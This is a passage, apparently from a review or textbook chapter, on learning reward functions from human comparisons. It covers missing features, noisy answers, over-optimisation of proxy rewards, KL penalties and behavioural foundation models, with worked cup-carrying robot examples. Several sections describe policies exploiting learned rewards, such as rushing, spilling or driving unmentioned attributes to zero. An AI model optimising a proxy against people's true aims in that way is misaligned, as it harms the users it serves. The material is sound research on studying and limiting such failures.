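Missing features also affect attempts to model moral judgements, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated 50 respondents for each set-up. Each scored the options with a randomly weighted sum of features and always chose the option with the higher score. The learner fitted a linear model to at most 50 answers, without access to some of the features, and then predicted 1,000 new choices.

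Accuracy fell as the share of missing features grew. Missing features also made active learning less useful. In active learning, an algorithm picks the question that it predicts will be most informative. After 30 questions, its advantage in accuracy over random questions was smaller when more features were missing. The algorithm estimates how informative a question is from its own model of the respondent, so its estimates are poor when that model lacks half of the relevant features.

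A short calculation shows how much accuracy to expect in a setting like this. Suppose that the features vary independently, that differences in true reward are roughly normal, and that the person makes no mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of the variation in those differences that comes from features in the feature set. A model with exactly the right weights on those features then predicts this fraction of choices correctly:

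$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

The accuracy ceiling is 85% for $f = 0.8$, 75% for $f = 0.5$ and 65% for $f = 0.2$. More comparisons can bring a learner up to this ceiling but not past it. The ceiling drops fastest at first, so a missing feature that accounts for only 5% of the variation lowers it to about 93%. Many of the wrong predictions are on close calls, though, so an engineer can't tell from 93% accuracy whether the missing feature is a minor detail or one that, like the food on the spoon, hardly matters until a policy starts to ignore it.

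### Relevant information in a form the model can't use

In the exoskeleton simulations, Park and Collins also compared a linear reward model with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that can fit many smooth curves. Both models had all the relevant outcomes and differed only in functional form. The Gaussian process kept improving as trials accumulated, while the linear model's error stalled above 10%.

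The Gaussian process had an advantage in this test because the researchers had drawn the users' rewards from the same family of curves that it assumes. They repeated the simulation with rewards from three other families, including polynomials and small neural networks. After 1,000 trials the error was between 6.4% and 7.7%, compared with 6.9% for the matching family, so the model evidently did not need to match the users exactly.

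Keswani and colleagues tested the same kind of error in moral judgements. Some of their simulated respondents weighted a feature differently depending on other features. For example, someone might care more about a patient's dependants when the patient is young. A linear model can't represent these interactions between features, and its accuracy fell as their number grew. When there were few interactions relative to the number of features, active learning still did better than random questions after 30 comparisons.

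A flexible reward model can also fail. In another task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, moves far enough from the previous point of contact, and presses no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all the measurements needed to identify a scratch, including those from the previous moment. Its policy succeeded 1.3% of the time, against 97% for a policy trained on the true reward. Using more comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a policy that could do the task.

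Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that a rule based on a few variables that correlated with reward throughout a trajectory was easier to learn than one in which many variables matter only in combination. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even when the network has every measurement needed to compute it.

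### Answers whose errors depend on the behaviour shown

Li and colleagues left the reward model's inputs intact and corrupted the preference answers. Their main experiments used three simulated robots (Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped) and RIME, a learning method that tries to filter out wrong answers. They reversed 10% to 40% of the answers, either at random or according to one of eight patterns.

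RIME treats an answer as suspect when it strongly contradicts the current reward model. One of the error patterns reverses answers on the pairs that the model scores most nearly equally. Neither answer can strongly contradict the model on these pairs, so RIME tends not to filter out the errors. On HalfCheetah with 40% of answers reversed, the policy's average true reward was 309 with random errors and 2 with this pattern. It was 0.04 with a pattern that also favoured pairs of similar-looking trajectories.

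Other error patterns did less damage than random errors. With 30% of the answers on Walker reversed, agents averaged a true reward of 625 when the errors were linked to differences in joint torque, against 363 when the errors were random. Li and colleagues suggest that the torque-linked errors are easier to filter out because they share a visible property.

Across the three robots, the patterned errors did worse than random ones in 83% of cases at the 10% error rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. All eight patterns for a given robot and error rate are compared with the same five baseline runs, so if those runs happen to go well, all eight patterns look worse. The variation between runs was also often larger than the difference in averages. The large drops on HalfCheetah are therefore better evidence that patterned errors can ruin a policy than these percentages are that they usually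 do.

The pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take both images and text, to answer comparisons. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest of these models got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, little better than guessing. The policy trained on its answers still scored −201, whereas random errors at the same rate led to a score of −2,237 (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, and mixing those up does little harm.

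In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, the same model got 46.3% wrong and the policy failed. Mistakes on similar images were common there too, but in some cases the ball was partly hidden, and in one of these the judge missed a ball that was already in the goal. Consistently overlooking the ball would affect the learned reward much as if the ball were missing from the feature set, because the judge's answers would contain no information about how much the ball matters, even though the reward model has an input for it.

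### Preference accuracy and task success

None of the four teams collected comparisons from people, and they measured different things:

| Experiments | Errors tested | Source of answers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues | Hidden and irrelevant features, noisy answers | True reward function, sometimes with added noise | Preference accuracy, true reward, task success |
| Park and Collins | Missing and extra outcomes, wrong functional form | Simulated users with noisy answers | Preference error |
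| Keswani and colleagues | Missing features, wrong functional form | Simulated respondents | Preference accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Patterned errors in answers | True reward function with reversed answers, vision-language models | True reward |

Preference accuracy is fairly sensitive to missing features, but much less sensitive to an irrelevant input that causes problems only at extreme values. In Reacher, removing all irrelevant inputs improved test accuracy only slightly but greatly changed the policy. An experiment that measures only accuracy will therefore tend to make extra features look like a minor problem, regardless of their effect on the final policy.

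Random errors in answers can be just as hard to detect from validation accuracy. In further tests, Tien and colleagues had the simulated person answer according to the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing the better trajectory. In one test, this mislabeled fewer than 3% of pairs. The reward model predicted new comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect answers, but the policy trained on it was far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data that reached 98.5%.

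The EPIC distances in the feeding task show how this can happen. On the trajectories used for reward learning, the reward trained on noisy answers was slightly closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect answers (0.136 versus 0.165). On the trajectories that policies produced during training, it was slightly further away (0.164 versus 0.130), so choosing between the two models by their fit to the original data would have meant picking the worse one.

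## What optimisation does with an incomplete reward

Preference accuracy counts every comparison equally, but a policy optimised against a reward model moves towards whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 999 of 1,000 behaviours correctly but gives the worst behaviour the top score. That behaviour appears in 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so the model's preference accuracy is 99.8%. A policy that maximises the score will still choose the worst behaviour every time.

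A reward model can have a low error on its data but lead to a policy with large regret, meaning a true reward far below the best achievable. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Its main source is distributional shift, because optimisation moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but the error may have to be extremely low. To be sure that the worst of 1,000 behaviours isn't ranked first, the share of wrong predictions must be below 0.2%, and for a million behaviours, below 0.0002%.

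*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a finite set of possible world states. If people consider no state perfect, optimising a proxy (a stand-in for what they value) that misjudges only one state can lead to the worst outcome. In the paper's example, a proxy values three of the four settings of a railway junction exactly as people do, but gives the fourth, a crash, the top value. The result shows that such proxies exist, but not how often reward learning produces one.

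Small errors can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward $M$ for reaching a goal and then needs a long time to get back to it. The paper then adds one wrong feature, a reward of $M/20$ for each step spent at a useful stopping point on the way. If each trip to the goal took 1,000 steps, the intended behaviour would earn about $M/1000$ per step, so an agent that stayed at the stopping point would earn about 50 times as much.

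### Opposite failures from the same missing feature

In the cup example, the speed weight of −0.80 gives the highest score to the slowest behaviour. Unrestricted optimisation therefore picks D, standing still, which has a true reward of 0. Choosing at random among A, B and C, the behaviours that people compared, would have given an average true reward of 0.53.

If people had compared only A and B, the fitted weight would have been +0.6. The model would predict the recorded answers perfectly, because a single weight can match a single pair exactly. But optimisation would pick C, rushing, which has a true reward of −1. The robot would then spill the coffee, whereas the full set of comparisons produces a robot that never delivers it. Knowing which feature is missing is therefore not enough to predict how the policy will fail.

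Collecting more comparisons as the policy changes would reveal the failure but not fix it. Once the robot started rushing, people could compare C with A and B, which would lower the weight to −0.80 and make the robot stand still. Further comparisons could change the weight again, but no weight on speed alone ranks brisk walking highest.

### When attributes compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models people's true utility $U$ as a continuous function that increases with each of $L$ attributes of the world. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. The function $C$ also increases with every attribute, because increasing any of them uses resources. The robot receives a proxy utility function that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it gradually changes the world until the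 proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total is about 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rose at first but eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

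The robot drives the unmentioned attributes down because this frees resources for the mentioned ones. Suppose it has settled on a state where an unmentioned attribute is still above its lower bound. It could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a mentioned attribute, so it had not reached the maximum. If the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute must therefore be at its lower bound.

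*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path to a door. The robot's reward covers only reaching the door, so it has no preference against breaking the vase, and going around would take longer and earn no extra reward.

A low value for an unmentioned attribute isn't always a disaster, so the main theorem needs a further condition. For every utility level $u$, the set

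$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in any direction without reaching a state that is infeasible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can become arbitrarily costly. More exactly, for every $u$, every such proxy and every unmentioned attribute, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's lower bound is below it, optimisation eventually takes true utility down to $u$ or lower.

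The proof extends the argument about freeing resources. Compactness ensures that, among feasible states with utility of at least $u$, some state has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound allows it, the robot can beat that score by reducing the unmentioned attribute a little further. The states with the highest scores therefore all have utility below $u$, and the robot eventually reaches them.

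### Which conditions are demanding

The theorem depends heavily on how low an unmentioned attribute can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates this with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can fall below zero, true utility is $x + y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness gives $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a utility of 4.25. Utility therefore falls if the world started at (3, 3), where it was 6, but rises if the world started at (2, 2), where it was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so by itself it doesn't establish that optimisation makes things worse.

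Compactness is also too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Neth points out that a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes instead that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state that minimises it is worse than the present one. Under this condition, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, that state is worse than the starting point. The condition seems easier to defend for a particular robot, because a designer can ask whether losing one specific thing completely would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere.

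The constraint also relies on a strong assumption. It increases with every attribute, so the robot can always give up one attribute while keeping the others, but real attributes are often linked. For example, a robot rewarded for the amount of coffee delivered can't increase its reward by spilling the coffee, even if its reward has no feature for spills. The result concerns the long run and gives no estimate of how much optimisation is safe.

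Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in ways that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover. They assume that the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. The weight of +0.6 in the cup example fits this assumption if avoiding spills is the omitted attribute, and optimisation picks the behaviour that spills most. The weight of −0.80 violates the assumption, and the robot ends up with no spill risk. Cross and colleagues also find conditions under which even a proxy that depends on every attribute leads to a bad outcome.

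### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest requiring the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Penalising all changes to the world is simpler, but it also discourages changes that people want. In an example from Shah and Krasheninnikov, a robot asked for coffee might buy it instead of making it, because making it affects the water supply and the coffee maker.

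Their other remedy is for a person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in true utility per unit of resource. This guarantees local improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. If the person also holds all other attributes constant and lets the robot trade only between the most and least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best feasible state, provided that utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

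Neth objects that this procedure requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, when they use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters. He considers a weaker rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse. A person could tell whether this has happened by comparing behaviour before and after each round of optimisation, without naming the missing feature. But even this rule can fail, because harm may appear only after a delay or have another cause.

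### New agents trained on an old reward

When people keep comparing new trajectories from an improving policy, good final behaviour doesn't prove that the reward model is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training an agent and a reward model together, freezing the reward model, and then using it to train a new agent from scratch. They simulated the human comparisons by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the environment's true reward.

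One experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions. The agent's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, ten reward models were learned and five new agents were trained on each model, making 50 new agents per setting. More training raised the original agents' true reward but lowered that of the new agents.

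McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the trajectories in the comparisons. Most trajectories from the 8-million-step runs showed good running, whereas those from the 1-million-step runs covered good and bad movement more evenly. A new agent starts out moving badly, so it needs accurate rewards for bad movement, and the longer runs provided little data on it. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and saw no significant effect of this kind in a simpler environment with few states.

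In that environment, an agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the other room, and some reward models wrongly gave parts of it very high scores. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original agent, because the networks' mistakes partly cancelled out. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the problem.

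No relevant feature was missing from these reward models. Averaging networks can reduce errors that differ between them, but if five networks all lack an input for spills, their average won't account for spills either. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't train a new agent, the method has at most learned a policy, with the reward model as an aid.

### Staying close to a reference policy

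Developers of language models usually limit over-optimisation with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before preference training:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average learned reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the reference policy, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. To get the best policy under this objective, multiply the reference probability of each behaviour by $\exp(\hat R/\beta)$ and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Behaviour that the reference policy never produces therefore keeps a probability of zero, and rare behaviour needs a much higher learned reward to become common.

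Suppose the cup-carrying robot's reference policy walks slowly 49% of the time, walks briskly 49% of the time, and rushes or stands still 1% of the time each. With the learned weight of +0.6, weakening the penalty has these effects:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Learned reward | Share of runs that rush | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 1% | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 4% | 1.34 |
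| 0.3 | 1.21 | 12% | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 89% | −0.72 |
| No penalty | 1.80 | 100% | −1.00 |

The learned reward rises throughout optimisation, while the true reward peaks and then collapses. Among ordinary runs, faster ones are usually better, and this stops being true only when rushing becomes common. With the weight of −0.80, the learned reward favours slower behaviour from the start, so no penalty strength improves on the reference policy, and a strong penalty can only keep the loss small.

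Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a general guarantee for learned rewards that have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat R}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\hat R$ are the gains in true and learned reward over the reference policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how much the two policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. In the cup example, $r$ is about 0.62. At $\beta = 0.6$ the theorem guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.058, and the actual gain is 0.077. For a policy that always rushes, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the theorem guarantees no gain.

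The usual penalty compares the trained policy's actions with the reference policy's in each state, which may not be enough for long tasks. Small changes in action can add up and take an agent to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step could still take glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore recommend penalising differences in the states the policies reach.

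In their pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and its reward omits the political cost of some decisions. The reference policy had a true reward of −12.26, and optimisation without a penalty reduced it to −29.57. With the usual penalty on actions, the true reward was −12.20, almost no improvement on the reference policy. The best penalty on states reached −10.24, only about a fifth of the way from the reference policy to the −2.65 achieved by a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which an engineer normally can't observe.

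A penalty for departing from the reference policy discourages good and bad departures alike. If the reference policy rarely does the right thing, staying close to it prevents improvement, even when plenty of comparisons favour the better behaviour. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls this underoptimisation. It also shows that a small departure can still do harm when the comparisons come from a different source than the reference policy. In a choice among three options, a bad option with very little data can win a comparison by luck. The paper constructs cases where this causes several methods, including DPO, to fall short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%.

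## Agents trained in advance on a fixed set of reward features

Two-stage learning trains a policy after people have given their answers, but some agents do most of this training before they meet a user. They assume a set of reward features and learn a policy for every possible weighting of them. To adapt to a person, the agent finds that person's weights and retrieves the matching policy. The feature set therefore limits both what the agent can learn about the user and what it can do.

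### Successor features

Training such a family requires a cheap way to evaluate one policy under many different rewards. Suppose the reward at each step is $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists the feature values at that step. A policy's value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[w\cdot\phi_0 + \gamma\, w\cdot\phi_1 + \gamma^2\, w\cdot\phi_2 + \dots\right]$$

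The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the sum and the average:

$$V^\pi = w \cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\right] = w \cdot \psi^\pi$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the policy's successor features, the expected discounted totals of each feature. It doesn't depend on $w$, so an agent that has $\psi^\pi$ can evaluate the policy for any user without running it again.

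If the designer of the cup-carrying robot adds spill risk to the feature set, each row of the cup table gives a policy's feature totals, for example (2, 0.2) for brisk walking. With people's true weights of 1 and −2, brisk walking is worth 1.6. For someone in a hurry, with weights of 1 and −0.4, brisk walking is worth 1.92 and rushing is worth 2.2.

Successor features also depend on the current state and the next action, so an agent can pick the action with the highest $w \cdot \psi$. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) shows that they follow the same kind of recursion as ordinary values. The total from now on equals the current features plus $\gamma$ times the total from the next step on, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn successor features.

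### Retrieving a policy by its weights

Multi-objective agents use features that a designer has named. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, trained simulated robots to find objects in a house, with objectives such as time efficiency, exploration and safety. In every training episode they drew random weights for the objectives, gave them to the policy as an input and used them to calculate its reward. The trained policy can therefore follow different preferences when given different weights. Weights of (1, 0, 0) suit a user in a hurry, and (0, 0.3, 0.7) suit one whose child has just fallen asleep.

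Behavioural foundation models learn their features as well. They train on recordings of behaviour without reward labels. They often use a few hundred features, which need not match anything a person would name. For each weight vector $z$, the model learns a policy $\pi_z$ to maximise the reward $\phi \cdot z$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features.

To retrieve a policy when the user can supply a reward function, the agent first computes the reward for a sample of recorded states, typically thousands. It then uses linear regression to find the weights $z$ that bring $\phi \cdot z$ closest to those rewards, and runs $\pi_z$.

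When people give comparisons, the agent instead fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry model. Hwang and colleagues had at most five weights to fit. They also let people compare groups of trajectories, with each group produced using one weight vector. In tests with human raters, they found this 17.8% more effective than comparing single trajectories.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, do the same for a behavioural foundation model. They average the learned features over each recorded segment and look for the $z$ that best separates preferred segments from rejected ones. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. The derivation assumes a reward that is linear in the learned features, with $z$ as its weights, although they describe the method as needing no reward model. Any property that these features don't capture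 is therefore missing from this reward too.

Avoiding a separately trained reward network still helped. A version of the method that also adjusts the features and policies averaged 847 across four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 714 when Yang and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry reward model instead.

### Comparing whole policies

Comparisons between single trajectories can mislead when a policy's results vary. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one policy that randomly produces good or bad trajectories and another that always produces mediocre ones. Comparing one trajectory from each doesn't show which policy the user prefers, so the paper's algorithm asks the user to compare whole policies.

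The algorithm assumes that the agent knows its environment and $k$ objectives, but not the user's weights. It finds the best policy for each objective, and the user compares these policies to select a benchmark. It then adds policies with linearly independent objective totals and uses further comparisons to estimate how much the user values each one relative to the benchmark. These ratios give linear equations for the weights. The number of comparisons grows slightly faster than $k$.

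People compare policies here, but the algorithm still converts their answers into weights on a fixed set of features. It has as many equations as unknowns, so it will usually find an exact solution even if the user cares about something outside the $k$ objectives. An exact solution leaves no residual error to reveal the omission, though an implausible negative weight might.

The way the algorithm shows policies to people can also hide a missing feature. Shao and colleagues prove that at most $k+1$ trajectories, each with a probability, can match a policy's average on every objective. For example, a user might compare a subway ride that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. But the match covers only the listed objectives. If spills aren't among them, the chosen trajectories might include no spill even when the policy spills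 on one run in five.

### Rewards inside and outside the span

The span of a feature set is the set of all rewards that can be written as a weighted sum of its features. The retrieved policy is optimal if the user's reward is in the span, the agent has the exact weights, and training has worked perfectly. According to *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), the retrieved policies depend only on the span, so rescaling or recombining features makes no difference in theory.

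Forward-backward models, a type of behavioural foundation model, can in principle represent any reward, but *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that doing so exactly in a continuous world would take infinitely many dimensions. With $d$ dimensions, these models too are exactly optimal only for a $d$-dimensional family of rewards.

When the reward is outside the span of the features, regression splits it into a part the features can express and a remainder they can't. The agent retrieves the policy for the first part and ignores the remainder. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the reward is orthogonal to every feature. All the weights are then zero, and the regression gives the agent no guidance.

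When a reward lies outside the span of the features, the regression weights generally depend on which states the agent samples, just as the weight on speed depended on which pairs people compared. For a reward inside the span, any sample that is varied enough gives the same weights. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that ignoring the part of a reward outside the span is best on average if rewards are white noise, meaning roughly that knowing the reward in one state doesn't help predict the reward in another. This assumption is a poor fit for someone who dislikes spills wherever they happen, because that person's rewards are related across states.

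Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound on the cost of using a reconstructed reward $\hat r$ in place of the true reward $r$. Let $m(x)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $x$ under the best policy for $r$, and $\hat m(x)$ the same under the best policy for $\hat r$. For a fixed starting state,

$$\text{loss in true value} \;\le\; \sum_x |\hat m(x) - m(x)| \;\times\; \max_x |\hat r(x) - r(x)|$$

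The proof uses the fact that the second policy is at least as good as the first under $\hat r$. Therefore, $\hat r$ can overstate the second policy's advantage in true value only through reward errors in states that the two policies visit at different rates. The loss is zero if the reconstruction is exact or if a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour.

The bound is too loose to certify an agent with a missing feature. With $\gamma = 0.98$, each policy's discounted visits add up to 50, so the first factor reaches 100 when the two policies visit entirely different states. An error of 0.5 in a single state then raises the bound to 50. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no policy can lose more than that, so the bound is uninformative. It also assumes that both policies are exactly optimal for their rewards, but policies in a trained family are only approximately so.

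### Good policies with the wrong weights

An agent can infer the wrong weights and so fail even when its family of policies contains a good one. In the cup example with both features, the agent chooses brisk walking whenever the penalty on spill risk is between about 0.56 and 5 times the weight on speed. People's true ratio is 2, so the agent can make fairly large errors and still walk briskly. But if it infers a ratio of 0.4, it rushes. Showing people both behaviours would correct this without anyone needing to know the right ratio, since about 93% of people prefer brisk walking to rushing.

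Tu and colleagues show how much the choice of weights can matter. Ordinary least squares counts every sampled state equally, so a few highly rewarding states have little influence on the fit. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between high-reward states and the rest, without moving too far from the original fit. The features and policies stay fixed, so within each row of this table only the weights differ:

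| Test | Least squares | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nine navigation and manipulation environments, five kinds of features | 28.7% success | 35.1% success |
| 45 humanoid movement tasks, as a share of an expert's return | 50% | 65% |
| One maze, 500 features | 9.2% success | 79.6% success |
| 50 humanoid target poses | 14.4% success | 50.0% success |

The first three rows use BLS. In the last row, the weights come directly from the model's representation of the target pose. BLS raises that result only slightly further, to 51.6%.

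In the maze, least squares had reached 74.3% with 50 features. Adding features without adding reward samples made its results much worse, so a larger feature set can hurt performance even though it may cover more rewards. Poor results also don't prove that the family lacks a good policy. On a task with two cubes, one model succeeded 2.8% of the time with least squares and 25.6% with BLS.

To find better weights, Sikchi and colleagues' method LoLA draws several weight vectors near the current estimate, runs the policy for each one for a fixed number of steps, and moves the estimate towards the vectors whose policies earned more reward than the others. The search adjusts only a few hundred numbers, while the policy network has millions of parameters. Within 20 episodes, performance improved by about 10% on standard control tasks and 40% on the humanoid. Another search method they tested performed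 consistently better when trained on the true reward than on the reconstructed one.

Trying out policies doesn't always help, however. In Tu and colleagues' nine environments, LoLA had an average success rate of 27.7% after 20 episodes per task, slightly below the 28.7% of least squares. A related method, ReLA, averaged 20.8%. Both probably did worse because these tasks give reward only for success, so a search provides little information when nearly all its trials fail. A person comparing two failed attempts might still see that one came closer to succeeding.

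Both papers used numerical rewards instead of human comparisons for the search. Their features were learned without those rewards, so the rewards were probably partly outside the features' span. The experiments are good evidence that regression often misses the best policy in a family. They don't show what happens when a specific feature is missing, because neither team deliberately removed a property that the task depended on.

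### Policies that are absent from the family

No choice of weights produces a good policy if the family doesn't contain one. With speed as the only feature, the cup-carrying robot's family contains only rushing and standing still, because no weight on speed ranks either kind of walking highest. A person who compares the two available policies will choose standing still, even though brisk walking would be better. Di Ventura and colleagues note that searching a trained family only selects among the behaviours it represents.

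The family of policies can include the best behaviour even when a feature is missing. Suppose the designer adds the square of the speed to the feature set. The family then contains a policy for the reward $4s - s^2$, which is highest at a brisk walk, $s = 2$. People could find this policy by comparing behaviours, even though no policy in the family responds to spill risk. But if somebody filled the cup so full that even brisk walking spilled coffee, the policy would not slow down.

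To tell whether the agent lacks a suitable policy or has the wrong weights, the designer can include a behaviour from outside the family, such as a human demonstration, in the comparisons. If people prefer it to every policy the agent can retrieve, better weights won't be enough. The designer then has to add features or extend the search to policies outside the family.

Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this by comparing a search of the fixed family with a version that also adjusts the features and policies. The comparisons came from a script that knew the true reward. The table shows average scores over four tasks for each simulated body, with a third method that fits weights to the true reward by regression:

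| Body | Fixed family, comparisons | Fixed family, true reward | Adjusted family, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 386 | 622 |
| Walker | 533 | 720 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 562 | 847 |
| Point mass | 69 | 399 | 571 |

On Walker and the point mass, wrong weights explain a large part of the adjusted family's advantage over the fixed one. Regression on the true reward retrieved much better policies from a fixed family of the same kind than the comparisons did, so a lack of good policies can't explain the whole gap. On Cheetah and Quadruped, the comparisons did better than the true reward, so even an exact reward doesn't guarantee good weights. Adjustment also failed on one of the point mass's four goals, where the adjusted model scored only 6. Yang and colleagues attribute this to uneven coverage in the recordings and too little information in the comparisons.

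Guarantees about learning a user's weights don't cover policies the agent lacks. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, analyse an agent that learns the weights by trying policies and observing rewards. Over $n$ episodes with $d$ features, its total shortfall grows roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt{n}$, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. But the proof assumes that the reward is a linear combination of the features plus random noise, and it measures the shortfall against the policy the agent would retrieve with the correct weights.

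### Learning the feature set from other people

A designer can also learn features from people's preferences, instead of choosing them by hand or learning them from unlabelled behaviour. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They use comparisons from many raters to learn a shared set of reward features and separate weights for each rater. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. This adapts the reward model but not a family of policies, so a separate step still has to optimise the replies.

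Their theory bounds the difference between a model's average error on the collected answers and its error across the whole population of users. With a fixed number of raters, this bound doesn't shrink to zero however many comparisons each one answers, because extra answers from the same raters provide no information about people outside the group. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

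For example, suppose errors range from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.27 for ten raters who answer 100 questions each, and about 0.02 for 1,000 raters who answer one each.

In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that the benefit of personal weights increased with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed. A varied group makes it more likely that someone's choices reveal a feature a new user will care about. If nobody in the group cared about that feature, the training data contain no signal for learning it, and the new user's comparisons can only change the weights on the features the model already has.

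## Searching over behaviours by comparison

Preference-based search can work without reward features. After each comparison, the algorithm updates either its estimate of how good each policy is or a pool of candidate policies. It then uses the result to choose what to run next.

The case for this approach is that people judge the whole behaviour. Someone who sees coffee on the floor will prefer the other run, whether or not the designer thought of spills. In the cup example, people prefer brisk walking (B) to each of the alternatives:

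| Duel | Share of answers that favour B | Answers needed for a 95% chance that the majority favours B |
|---|---|---|
| B against A (walks slowly) | 65% | about 30 |
| B against D (stands still) | 83% | 5 |
| B against C (rushes) | 93% | 3 |

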